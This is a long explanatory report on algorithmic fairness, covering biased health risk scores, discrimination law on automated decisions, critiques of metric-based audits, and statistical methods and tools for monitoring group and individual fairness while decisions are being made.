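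The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that some products on sale have almost no measurable bias but still wrong people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes journalists' test of a tool that scores job applicants on video. The score for the same video rose considerably when the journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its products predict job performance. He argues that such a tool demeans applicants, who must work out how to raise their scores, even if it produces no gap between groups.

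### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at one large hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker.

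The score was close to fair as a prediction of cost. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same later costs on average, so the score was roughly calibrated within groups. But at the same score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses on average. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

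The two results are compatible because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. Unequal access to care was one reason. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in illness would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

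A developer who debiased this model against its own target would have found almost nothing to correct. The researchers found the problem only because they could link the scores to patients' health, which the model did not predict. They then worked with the company that made the software to train a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This change of target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%, which a fairness constraint on the old target could not have done.

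### Why a court cannot read the answer off a metric

Discrimination law compares people, but it does not fix in advance which people to compare. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give a fictional example in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*. A company has a reputation for not hiring women, so only very strong women apply. To improve its record, it accepts men and women at equal rates. A model trained on these decisions learns to apply a higher standard to women than to men, even though it accepts the same share of each.

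Statistical parity compares the hiring rates of all the women and men who applied, and in this example it shows no gap. But a rejected woman would compare herself with a man with the same qualifications who got the job, and under EU law one such comparison can be enough to show direct discrimination. The three researchers suggest comparing the applicants with the wider population, which would at least show that few women had applied. Two of them work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits of this kind, but the example does not depend on its product.

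Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make the general argument in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, which reviews case law from the EU's Court of Justice and national courts. Judges decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large a gap is too large and what evidence counts. They rely sometimes on statistics and sometimes on common sense. The three authors regard this flexibility as deliberate because it lets judges respond to new forms of discrimination. They conclude that developers cannot write the legal test for discrimination into software in advance.

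One proposed starting point for courts is a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. Among people who are alike in some relevant respect, it compares a group's share of those who lost out with its share of those who did not. For example, a welfare office might investigate 30% of single parents and 10% of other applicants, where 400 of 1,000 female applicants and 50 of 1,000 male applicants are single parents.

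| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Single parents investigated | 120 of 400 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Other applicants investigated | 60 of 600 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| All applicants investigated | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

Overall, women are considerably more likely to be investigated, but there is no gap between women and men with the same family situation. Which comparison matters depends on whether the office may treat single parents with more suspicion, which a court would have to decide.

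If a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage, the court asks whether the rule is justified. In the Greek police case, the Court of Justice accepted that some police work requires physical strength. But it doubted that height was a good measure of strength, and pointed out that the police could test candidates' physical ability directly, which would exclude fewer women. The court compared the rule with alternatives that the police had not tried and weighed its aim against the harm, which requires information that a confusion matrix does not contain.

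Equal final results are not always a defence in American law either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test as the first step towards promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because the law protects individuals and they had lost their chance at the first step. A company runs the same risk if it corrects the final results of a hiring process but leaves a discriminatory filter inside it.

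### When the correction is itself open to challenge

Removing bias usually requires using the protected characteristic, and whether that is lawful depends partly on how it is done. Setting a different threshold for each group is the simplest method and the most open to legal challenge. Since 1991, American law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An engineer who equalised a hiring model's selection rates by post-processing its outputs could satisfy the chosen metric by doing what the statute forbids.

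American credit law also generally prohibits lenders from taking an applicant's race into account, so they usually could not recalibrate a credit model for each racial group, although doing so narrowed the gap in the experiment on shifting data. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though their statistics showed different risks. A model can therefore be unlawful because it uses sex, even if that makes it more accurate for both men and women.

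Employers have more legal freedom to reduce racial disparities before they make decisions than afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The court also said that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. By analogy, developers are probably safer if they compare several candidate models before launch and choose a less discriminatory one than if they change the results afterwards. The current federal retreat from disparate impact makes changing results afterwards even riskier, because it weakens the defense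 that *Ricci* left open.

EU law permits "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage, within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed an individual man's circumstances to override the preference. A group-specific threshold looks much more like the Bremen rule, since it applies automatically, regardless of anything else about the person.

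Both cases concerned rules for choosing between people. It is less clear how a court would treat weights on training examples. Amsterdam used nationality to calculate such weights but not to score applicants, so two applicants who differed only in nationality would have received the same score. That makes direct discrimination harder to claim, though a Dutch applicant whose score rose because of the weights might still want to know why.

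### Duties that have nothing to do with equality

A public body needs legal authority for what it does, and Robodebt lacked it. Public bodies also have to give reasons, hear objections and respect privacy. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using System Risk Indication, which linked official databases to identify people for fraud investigations. The court held that the legislation failed to justify such a serious intrusion into private life because the public could not check how the system worked. The judges did not have to establish that the system discriminated.

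The Supreme Court of Canada separated these duties from equality more clearly in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The prison service had used psychological risk assessments on an Indigenous prisoner without checking whether they worked for Indigenous people. His constitutional equality claim failed for lack of evidence, but he won because the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate.

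People cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. MiDAS sent claimants two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but neither explained why it thought they had lied. For many fully automated decisions, European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved and to human review.

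Johari (2026) argues in *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* that discrimination and the lack of a remedy reinforce each other. If nobody can see how a system reached its results, bias goes uncorrected, and the people affected cannot get the evidence to prove it. One of the article's examples is a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matched records on 30 million residents and cancelled 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019. According to research on such systems, false matches are concentrated among people with common names, incomplete records or names that officials have spelled in several ways. Many of them are poor, but people whose names officials misspell are not a protected group, so an ordinary bias audit would not look for them.

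Narayanan thinks companies and governments have been much more willing to reduce statistical disparities than to provide real appeals. Appeals require staff, and organisations often buy these systems to save on staff.

### Is the model the wrong thing to examine?

These cases support a broader criticism. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to abstraction, the habit of defining a piece of software by its inputs and outputs so that engineers can ignore everything around it. This works well for a sorting routine. Fairness, they argue, is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, so drawing the boundary around the model leaves out much of what decides whether the result is fair. They describe five "traps":

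- framing: failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold
- portability: reusing a tool in a setting for which nobody designed it, as the Canadian prison service did
- formalism: assuming that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness, including its procedural and contested parts
- ripple effect: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it
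- solutionism: never asking whether the best answer involves technology at all

Narayanan calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, if "algorithm" means only the statistical component. He asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime he might commit, or to a score he cannot challenge. Stevenson and Mayson, whose work Narayanan cites, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They inferred from the answers that a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify even a short detention, and concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, equalising COMPAS's errors by race would distribute unjustified detention more evenly.

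His best evidence that auditing the model alone is too narrow comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. The change benefited white defendants more than Black defendants overall, but within each county the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their practice more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An auditor who examined only the scores could not have found this cause, because it depended on how judges responded to them.

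Narayanan would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation, its staff, its software and the people subject to its decisions together. Some questions about them are still quantitative. An agency can compare the benefit of a more accurate model with that of spending the same money on helping more people, or count what appeals cost. Other questions are political, such as how far a company must compensate for residential segregation. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain areas, and that a Black resident was less than half as likely as a white one to live in one of them. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the company's obligation in such cases a matter for public debate, which no fairness definition can settle.

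Measuring disparities is still useful because people can act on the results. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening résumés after finding it was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan cites both cases himself, and credits public scrutiny and the threat of legal action for the changes. In the health study, a measured disparity helped the researchers discover that the algorithm had the wrong target, and then let them measure how much a new target helped. Someone who had looked only at the hospital's organisation might have missed the problem.

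Human decisions are also biased, and usually harder to inspect. Amsterdam knew about its caseworkers' bias only because it had measured it to compare them with a model. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Rejecting every imperfect model would mean giving up gains like these. However, the gains are simulated, and Kentucky shows that judges may not follow the predictions as a simulation assumes.

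Bias removal also does not reliably achieve its narrower aim of making a system fairer. Johari cites a test of 17 methods that improved fairness in 46% of cases and worsened both fairness and performance in 25%. A deployer therefore has to measure the effect of a correction.

The two sides are closer than the phrase "category error" suggests. In an earlier textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors wrote that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the system as a whole, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. On that view, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate the target, the rule and the staff, but the absence of a gap proves little. The Obermeyer study fits this view well, but Robodebt does not, because the useful warning there would have been a count of debts that proved wrong when people produced their payslips, regardless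 of their group.

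## How can software measure group unfairness as decisions are made?

A tally of decisions by group is the obvious tool for detecting a problem like Amsterdam's, where a corrected model began to treat women and men differently once it was live. A tally would not have exposed Robodebt, because the same bad arithmetic applied to everyone. The software for a tally is short, but it is much harder to tell how much of an observed gap is due to chance, especially if somebody checks the figures every day.

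### From a stream of events to an alarm

Imagine that the welfare office from the earlier examples installs a runtime monitor. The monitor receives a stream of events, one line for each thing that happens to a claim:

| Time | Event | Claim | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | decision | 501 | A | no flag |
| 3 March, 09:15 | decision | 502 | B | flag |
| 14 April, 16:40 | investigation closed | 502 | | correct claim |

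The office also has to write a specification, an exact statement of the property to check. Suppose it chooses statistical parity with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the shares flagged in groups A and B may differ by at most that much. The software can check this from decision events alone if the group column is filled in, but many deployers cannot fill it in. To check a specification about wrong flags, the software would also need the closed investigations, which it would match to the earlier decisions by claim number.

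The monitor updates a running estimate after each decision, so it does not need an archive of old claims. For each group, it stores the number of decisions so far, n, and the share flagged, R. When a new decision x arrives (1 for a flag, 0 for none), the monitor adds 1 to that group's n and replaces its R with ((n − 1) × R + x)/n. The estimated gap is the difference between the two groups' values of R.

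The monitor calculates a confidence interval around this estimate, a range that should contain the true gap with a stated probability. A cautious office would set the alarm to go off only when the whole interval lies outside the tolerance. An estimated gap of 8 points, give or take 2, would then trigger the alarm, but a gap of 8 points, give or take 9, would not, because the data would be consistent with both no gap and a very large one. Staff should therefore not treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the gap is within the tolerance.

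### Three meanings of "the gap"

The phrase "true gap" hides a choice. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, set it out with a model in which each decision is the toss of a coin. Heads might mean a flag, and the coin's "bias" is simply its probability of heads. Each group has its own coin, and the coin may change from one toss to the next, for example because the office retrains its model or different people start to apply. They define three measures:

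- outcome fairness: the share of tosses so far that came up heads
- average-bias fairness: the average probability of heads over all the tosses so far
- current-bias fairness: the probability of heads for the latest toss

Suppose the office flags group B's claims with a probability of 10% for 900 decisions, then lowers its threshold and flags the next 100 with a probability of 30%. By chance, it flags 131 of the 1,000 claims. The outcome measure is 13.1%, the average bias is 12% and the current bias is 30%. If group A's probability was 12% throughout, the two groups have the same average bias, but a group B claimant who applies today is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as a group A claimant.

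The monitor can calculate the outcome measure exactly by counting, but it has to estimate the other two because the probabilities can't be observed. The outcome measure shows what has already happened to claimants. A manager deciding whether to leave the system running needs the current bias, which is the hardest to estimate because only the most recent decisions are direct evidence of it.

### Why a daily check needs a wider interval

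Most textbook confidence intervals are designed for one look at the data. Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for a monitor, both defined in terms of δ, the probability of error that the office will accept, say 5%. A monitor is pointwise sound if, at any given time, its interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. It is uniformly sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its interval contains the true value at every time in the run.

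If an office tests a fresh batch of claims each month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one false alarm in 20 months is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it instead rechecks all the data collected so far, the risk grows more slowly because the checks share data and their errors tend to coincide. Even so, a pointwise sound monitor, which limits the risk of error only at each individual check, will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

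In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) used credit, census and health insurance data to measure how repeated testing affects false alarms. They simulated an auditor who runs a standard test after each batch of cases until it finds unfairness. This auditor flagged fair models as unfair far more often than the test's nominal error rate allowed. In the few instances where the auditor caught an unfair model sooner than the researchers' own method did, the auditor's false alarm rate was above 50%.

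One remedy is to divide the allowed error rate into shrinking portions, with half for the first batch, a quarter for the second and so on. The total stays below 5%, but by the tenth batch the evidence has to be so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 20,000 tries. In the experiments, this auditor was slow to detect real unfairness.

### How many decisions does it take?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple pointwise interval. If n decisions are independent and the probability of a flag is fixed, the observed share is within ε of that probability, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where

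ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

To get 95% confidence in the gap between two groups, the office can split the 5% chance of error equally between them, so δ is 0.025 and ln(2/δ) is 4.38. With 1,000 decisions in each group, ε is √(4.38/2,000), or 4.7 points. The two errors could be in opposite directions, so the office knows the gap only to within about 9 points either way. For a margin of 2 points, each group's ε must be 1 point, which requires n = 4.38/(2 × 0.01²), or about 21,900 decisions per group.

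That is for a single look. For an interval that holds at all times, Cano and colleagues give

ε = √(1.1 × [2 ln(π ln n / √6) + ln(2/δ)] / n).

| | Margin on the gap with 1,000 decisions per group | Decisions per group for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Single look | ±9.4 points | 21,900 |
| All times | ±19.6 points | about 108,000 |

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in total. On these figures, a monitor that ran throughout could have caught only an enormous gap.

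These figures are conservative, though, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any probability, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. If both groups' true rates were near 10%, the usual approximation would give a margin of about 2.6 points with 1,000 decisions each, but the guarantee would be only approximate. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once to both groups together, which is valid if their decisions are independent, cuts the single-look margin from 9.4 to 6.1 points and the number of decisions needed for a 2-point margin to about 9,200 per group. With any of these methods, halving the margin takes roughly four times as many decisions.

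### Betting against the system

A different approach designs the test for continuous checking from the start. Chugg and colleagues imagine a sceptic who bets, with play money, that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only what she has seen so far. Once the decisions are in, her wealth is multiplied by

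1 + λ × (Y_B − Y_A),

where Y is 1 for a flag and 0 for none. With a stake of 0.3, she gains 30% if the system flags only the person from group B, loses 30% if it flags only the person from group A, and otherwise breaks even.

If the two groups have the same probability of a flag, no stake has a positive expected profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of her wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An office that raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it.

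If the system is unfair, the sceptic's wealth tends to grow exponentially. In the welfare table at the start of this report, the office flagged 36% of group B and 23% of group A, a gap of 13 percentage points. The best constant stake against that system is about 0.31, which earns roughly 2% per pair, so her wealth reaches 20 after about 150 pairs on average. The all-times interval above would need about 2,300 decisions per group before its margin fell below that gap. The actual method takes longer than 150 pairs because the sceptic doesn't know the best stake in advance and has to learn it from earlier pairs. The expected wait is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap, so small gaps still take a long time to detect.

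An office that tolerates a gap of up to 5 points can split the sceptic's money between two games. In one, she bets that group B's rate is more than 5 points above group A's, and in the other, that it is more than 5 points below. Each game gets half the error budget, so its alarm threshold doubles to 40. A true gap of 6 points takes a very long time to detect, because the wait depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance.

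If a gap opens after months of fair decisions and stays open, the sceptic's wealth will still eventually reach the threshold. The researchers tested this on the census data by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its error limit, while even the batch test with shrinking portions sometimes exceeded its own. If a gap opens and then closes, the betting test may miss it. An alarm is evidence that a gap existed at some point, but the gap may have closed by the time the alarm sounds.

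Outside auditors often cannot watch real decisions and have to send the model test cases instead. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential testing to this situation and aims for a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible. The auditor draws cases from a fixed pool, so the verdict applies only to that pool, which may differ from real applicants. The auditor can also use the model's scores if they are available, but the paper treats results based on scores as a proxy for testing the decisions themselves.

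### What a monitor has to assume

A monitor for long-run fairness can't be useful without assumptions about how the system may change. Cano and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. Suppose an office has never flagged anyone in group B. If it never does, the long-run share flagged is 0. But if a new rule makes the office flag everyone in the group after claim number k, the long-run share is 1, because a finite number of early decisions doesn't affect a long-run average. The decisions up to claim k are the same in both cases, so a monitor can't use them to tell which share is right.

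The records are identical in both cases up to claim k, so a monitor must report the same interval in both. To be correct in both, the interval must run from 0% to 100%, which makes it useless. Waiting longer does not help, because k could always be larger.

The interval formulas in the previous example avoid this problem by assuming that each group's probability never changes, but this assumption can produce badly wrong results. Suppose a system switches at random, but very rarely, between a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time and one that comes up heads 10% of the time. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But after a long stretch of one coin, a monitor that assumes a single fixed coin will report with great confidence that the system is biased.

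*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed coin with a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. In the paper's lending example, an applicant from one of two groups arrives, the bank grants or refuses the loan, the borrower repays or defaults, and the next applicant arrives. The paper assumes that the chain's probabilities are unknown to the monitor but stay the same. Each visit to a given state is then a new toss of the same coin, so the standard formulas work again even though successive events depend on one another.

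Their monitor also calculates a single interval for a whole formula, such as the difference between two approval rates. An older method calculates an interval for each rate and adds up the errors, which loses more precision as formulas get longer. The researchers tested their monitor on simulated loans and college admissions. In the admissions simulation, it tracked how much qualified students spend on tuition to reach the cutoff. The intervals were centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 54 microseconds. Because the researchers built the simulations themselves, the results confirm that the mathematics and software work, but not that real banks behave like Markov chains.

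A monitor needs far more observations when the system's states are hidden. In another version of the lending example, the system had 171 states, but the monitor observed only each applicant's group and the bank's decision. To avoid a premature verdict like the one with the two coins, the monitor needs an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the system's behavior. The number of observations required grows in proportion to this limit. The available limit was about 170,000 steps, so the monitor would need around a trillion observations to narrow its margin on the gap in approval rates to 10 percentage points. After 700 million steps, its interval still covered every possible value. In a small test system, a tight limit of 7.45 steps gave much narrower intervals than a loose limit of 205.

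Some systems make decisions that change the people they assess. A bank that lends equally often to creditworthy members of two groups can seem fair and still lower the poorer group's credit scores, if it also lends to more people in that group who then default. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for the gap between the groups' average credit scores. It works only if the effect of each event on the average is known. For example, a repayment that raises one person's score by 1 point in a group of N people raises the group's average by 1/N.

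With this knowledge, the monitor can make old observations comparable with new ones. It subtracts from each score the total change in the group's average up to that time, which gives an estimate of the average at the start. It then averages these estimates and adds the total change to date to get the current average. In simulations, each update took 3 microseconds and the estimates closely followed the true gap. A bank that only maximised its profit ended up with a fairer distribution of credit scores than one that gave creditworthy applicants from both groups equal chances. A monitor that tracked only approval rates might have wrongly rated the second bank as fairer.

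In the researchers' second simulation, an agency divided inspectors among places where incidents occur, and the monitor compared the chances of an incident being discovered in two of those places. Both examples depend on knowing the rule by which conditions change. A real lender would have to know how credit agencies update their scores. It would also see repayments months after the loan, whereas the model treats them as immediate.

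### Writing the rule down: RTLola and FairMon

Real specifications also involve dates, such as whether a defendant reoffended within two years. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses such specifications in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. Engineers have also used RTLola for unmanned aircraft.

Their main test replayed the Broward County data on COMPAS in chronological order. Each event is either a screening, which includes the defendant's number, group and risk score, or a new offence, which includes only the defendant's number. The RTLola program opens a record for each defendant at the screening and keeps it for 730 days. It then checks whether a new offence arrived in that time and whether the score was above 6, which counts as high risk. It calculates each group's true and false positive rates from the finished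 records and raises an alarm if either rate differs between groups by more than 10 points.

The first few records could easily set off false alarms. If the only finished record in one group is a false positive and the only one in the other group is not, the gap is 100 points. The program therefore mixes in an initial guess:

estimated rate = (cases with a high score + guess × weight) / (all cases + weight).

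With a guess of 50% and a weight of 100, the same two records give rates of 51/101 and 50/101, a gap of 1 point. But the estimate also responds more slowly to a real gap. If the true gap is 15 points, the estimate will typically stay below 10 points until each group has more than 200 finished records.

The monitor could not confirm any false positives for the first two years, because it took that long to establish that a defendant had not reoffended. After that, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants passed the threshold in less than a month and stayed well above it. The researchers consider the two-year wait minor for a tool in long use. It may not have been minor for defendants scored during that time, but ProPublica's investigation of the same data came even later.

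Unlike the intervals above, the initial guess comes with no guarantee about false alarms, so the researchers chose its weight by simulation. In one test, a program assigned seminar places to student applicants in several ways. One method drew names at random, and another evened out the acceptance rates of men and women. With a threshold of 10 points and a weight of 80, the random method set off 187 times as many alarms as the other. With a weight of 30, it set off about 6 times as many. Whether those alarms are false depends on the fairness measure, because a random draw gives every applicant for a seminar the same chance but can still accept men and women at different rates.

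RTLola was fast enough for large systems and outperformed two databases doing the same job, but its programs were hard to write. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added an operator for conditional probabilities and a graphical display. The welfare office could now write its whole parity rule in one line:

```
trigger abs(flag.prob(given: group_b) - flag.prob(given: ¬group_b)) > 0.05
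```

The part of the COMPAS specification that deals with true positives shrank from 30 lines to 13. This matters because a lawyer or caseworker has some chance of spotting a mistake in one readable line.

The operator can measure average bias over the whole history or current bias over a recent window, such as the past week. If a gap of 20 points suddenly appeared after 100,000 fair decisions per group, the whole-history gap would pass 10 points only after another 100,000 decisions per group. A short window would show the change much sooner, but the estimate would fluctuate if the window contained few cases. FairMon's basic trigger compares the estimate with the threshold without accounting for the margin of error, so an office that uses short windows should expect false alarms.

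Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a public EU database of moderation decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each such decision, including whether they used automation. The researchers examined the Google Play Store's decisions in December 2025 by the language of the content. Automation handled more than 90% of decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but approached 100% at weekends.

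The researchers suggest that there may be too few human moderators who are fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern does look like a result of staffing, because if German-speaking moderators have weekends off, the automated share rises even if the software makes no more decisions than usual. The comparison doesn't measure whether people or software make more mistakes, so it can't establish whether German speakers are better or worse off. It also covers only content that Google acted on, so it can't show whether more harmful content on the store goes undetected in one language than in another.

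FairMon could in principle monitor such a database from day to day. In one query, filtering the records before download cut a day's data from 5.5 million records to about 380,000, and the loading time from nearly two hours to eight minutes. So far, the published tests of RTLola and FairMon for fairness have used simulations or recorded decisions, with nobody waiting to act on the alarms.

### From a gap to its cause

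If the welfare office's monitor is uniformly sound and raises an alarm, the office has good evidence that its system flags the two recorded groups at rates more than 5 points apart. The office does not yet know why the rates differ or whether the difference is unlawful.

Differences between the applicants may explain a gap between groups. In the earlier example of single parents, the gap between women and men disappeared within each family situation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Baumeister and colleagues point out that the same can happen at a university where men and women apply to different departments. Their monitor can check conditional statistical parity, which compares men and women within each department, but somebody has to specify in advance which factors are legitimate grounds for comparison.

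Finer comparisons also need more data. To know the gap to within 2 points in each of ten departments, the university would need about 21,900 decisions per group in each, or 219,000 per group overall. Checking several characteristics on the same data requires a smaller increase. An office that monitors eight gaps can divide its 5% chance of error among them, which raises the requirement from 21,900 to about 32,300 decisions per group.

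Different base rates can also cause an alarm about error rates. If two groups' rates of reoffending are far enough apart, an equalized-odds monitor like the one for COMPAS will usually raise an alarm about a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups, however carefully the developers built the tool. This follows from the conflict that Chouldechova proved.

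## Can a monitor flag a single unfair decision or a broken legal rule?

A monitor that compares groups may need thousands of decisions before it can raise an alarm, and even then the alarm doesn't identify anyone the system treated wrongly. A claimant who wants to contest her own result could use software to search for a similar person who got a very different result, or for a rule that the office broke in her case, such as a deadline.

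### Similar people, similar results

Individual fairness is the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2012. For any two people,

difference between their outputs ≤ L × difference between their inputs,

where L is a constant that somebody has to choose. If L is 2 and two applicants' files differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, their scores may differ by at most 0.1.

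This fits one part of discrimination law better than group metrics do. In the earlier example of a company that held women to a higher standard, statistical parity showed no gap. If the model uses sex as an input, an engineer can expose the higher standard by changing only the sex on a rejected woman's file and running the model again. If the model relies on stand-ins for sex, the engineer has to identify and change those too.

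Robodebt would have passed this consistency test, because two people with the same annual income and the same fortnightly reports got the same false debt.

### Searching for a counterpart

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, turned individual fairness into a runtime monitor. Dwork's condition was hard to monitor because it covers every pair of possible people, including implausible ones. A constant L also can't permit a small jump in the scores while forbidding a large jump that is equally steep. Biewer and colleagues therefore replaced L with a function f, which can be stricter at some distances than at others, and compared each real applicant with invented ones. Each comparison gets a fairness score:

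fairness score = f(input distance) − output distance.

A negative score means that the system treats the two people more differently than f allows.

The monitor can't try every possible counterpart, so it searches for one with a low fairness score. It changes the real applicant's file slightly, runs the model on the altered file and calculates the score. If the score has dropped, the search continues from the altered file. If the score has risen, the search usually returns to the previous file, but it sometimes continues from the altered file to avoid getting stuck. When time runs out, the human overseer sees the applicant's result, the lowest fairness score and the counterpart that produced it.

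The paper uses an invented hiring system that combines five marks between 0 and 1 into one overall score. John has 0.5 each for education, experience, personality and mental ability, and 0.2 for special skills. The system gives him 0.12 points for each of the first four and 0.19 for skills, a total of 0.67. His counterpart, Synclair, has the same marks except for 0.13 in skills. That mark is just below a jump in the scoring, so she gets only 0.01 points for skills and 0.49 in total.

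- Input distance: √(0.07² / 5) = 0.0313
- Output distance: 0.67 − 0.49 = 0.18
- Allowed output distance: 0.001 + 4 × 0.0313 = 0.126
- Fairness score: 0.126 − 0.18 = −0.054

The gap is 43% larger than f allows, so the monitor raises an alarm. With a constant L, the monitor would have missed this case. In another version of the scoring, the researchers wanted to permit a harmless jump of 0.03 points, which required an L of about 6.7. An L that large would allow a gap of 0.21 between John and Synclair.

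A negative score proves that the system violated the chosen condition. The search may have missed a worse counterpart, however, so a positive score does not prove that the system met the condition, and Biewer and colleagues warn against displays that suggest it does. The alarm also does not show which of the two results is wrong, since the system may have been too generous to John.

### From diesel engines to university applicants

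The method comes from research on software doping, the practice of hiding functions in software that work against the user's interests. In the diesel emissions scandal, manufacturers programmed cars to clean their exhaust properly during the official test and less thoroughly on the road. Investigators could check for such programming by looking for a drive that closely resembles the official test but produces far more pollution.

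Biewer and colleagues tried this on two Audi A6 diesels. They recorded six drives, used them to predict nitrogen oxide emissions from speed and acceleration, and searched for speed profiles within 15 km/h of the official test. For the older car, they predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre on the official test and 182 on a similar drive, which exceeded their tolerance by 8. For the newer car, predicted emissions rose only from 9 to 11 in the worst case after 100 searches. They had not yet driven the suspicious profile in the real car, and a prediction from so few trips is a reason to test the older car but not evidence of manipulation.

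For decisions about people, they have only an invented case, which *Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, also describes. A university scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme, and the monitor flags three. One of them, Alexa, faces rejection, although a counterpart from a university ranked one place lower would get through. The overseer investigates and learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which suggests racial discrimination. Another flagged applicant scores much higher than his counterpart. The overseer decides that the system overrated him and rejects him, so an alarm can also lead to an applicant losing a place.

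The researchers call this a toy example and don't claim that the monitor is ready for real use. The example illustrates what an overseer could do with a good counterpart, but not how often the search would find one in a real system.

### Comparing each case with earlier ones

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, instead compare each new decision with real past decisions. When a new case arrives, their tool, Clemont, finds all earlier cases within a set distance of it and lists those with a substantially different result. Clemont therefore has to store every input and output, whereas the group monitors in the previous section could keep a few running totals and discard the files.

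In return, the tool's findings have no margin of error. If it reports two similar people with different results, both people exist, and one such pair is enough to raise an alarm. The tool also doesn't need to run the model, which helps a deployer who has bought a finished product. Because it compares recorded results, it could catch an office that treats similar claimants differently before and after a threshold change, which a search that runs only the current model can't do.

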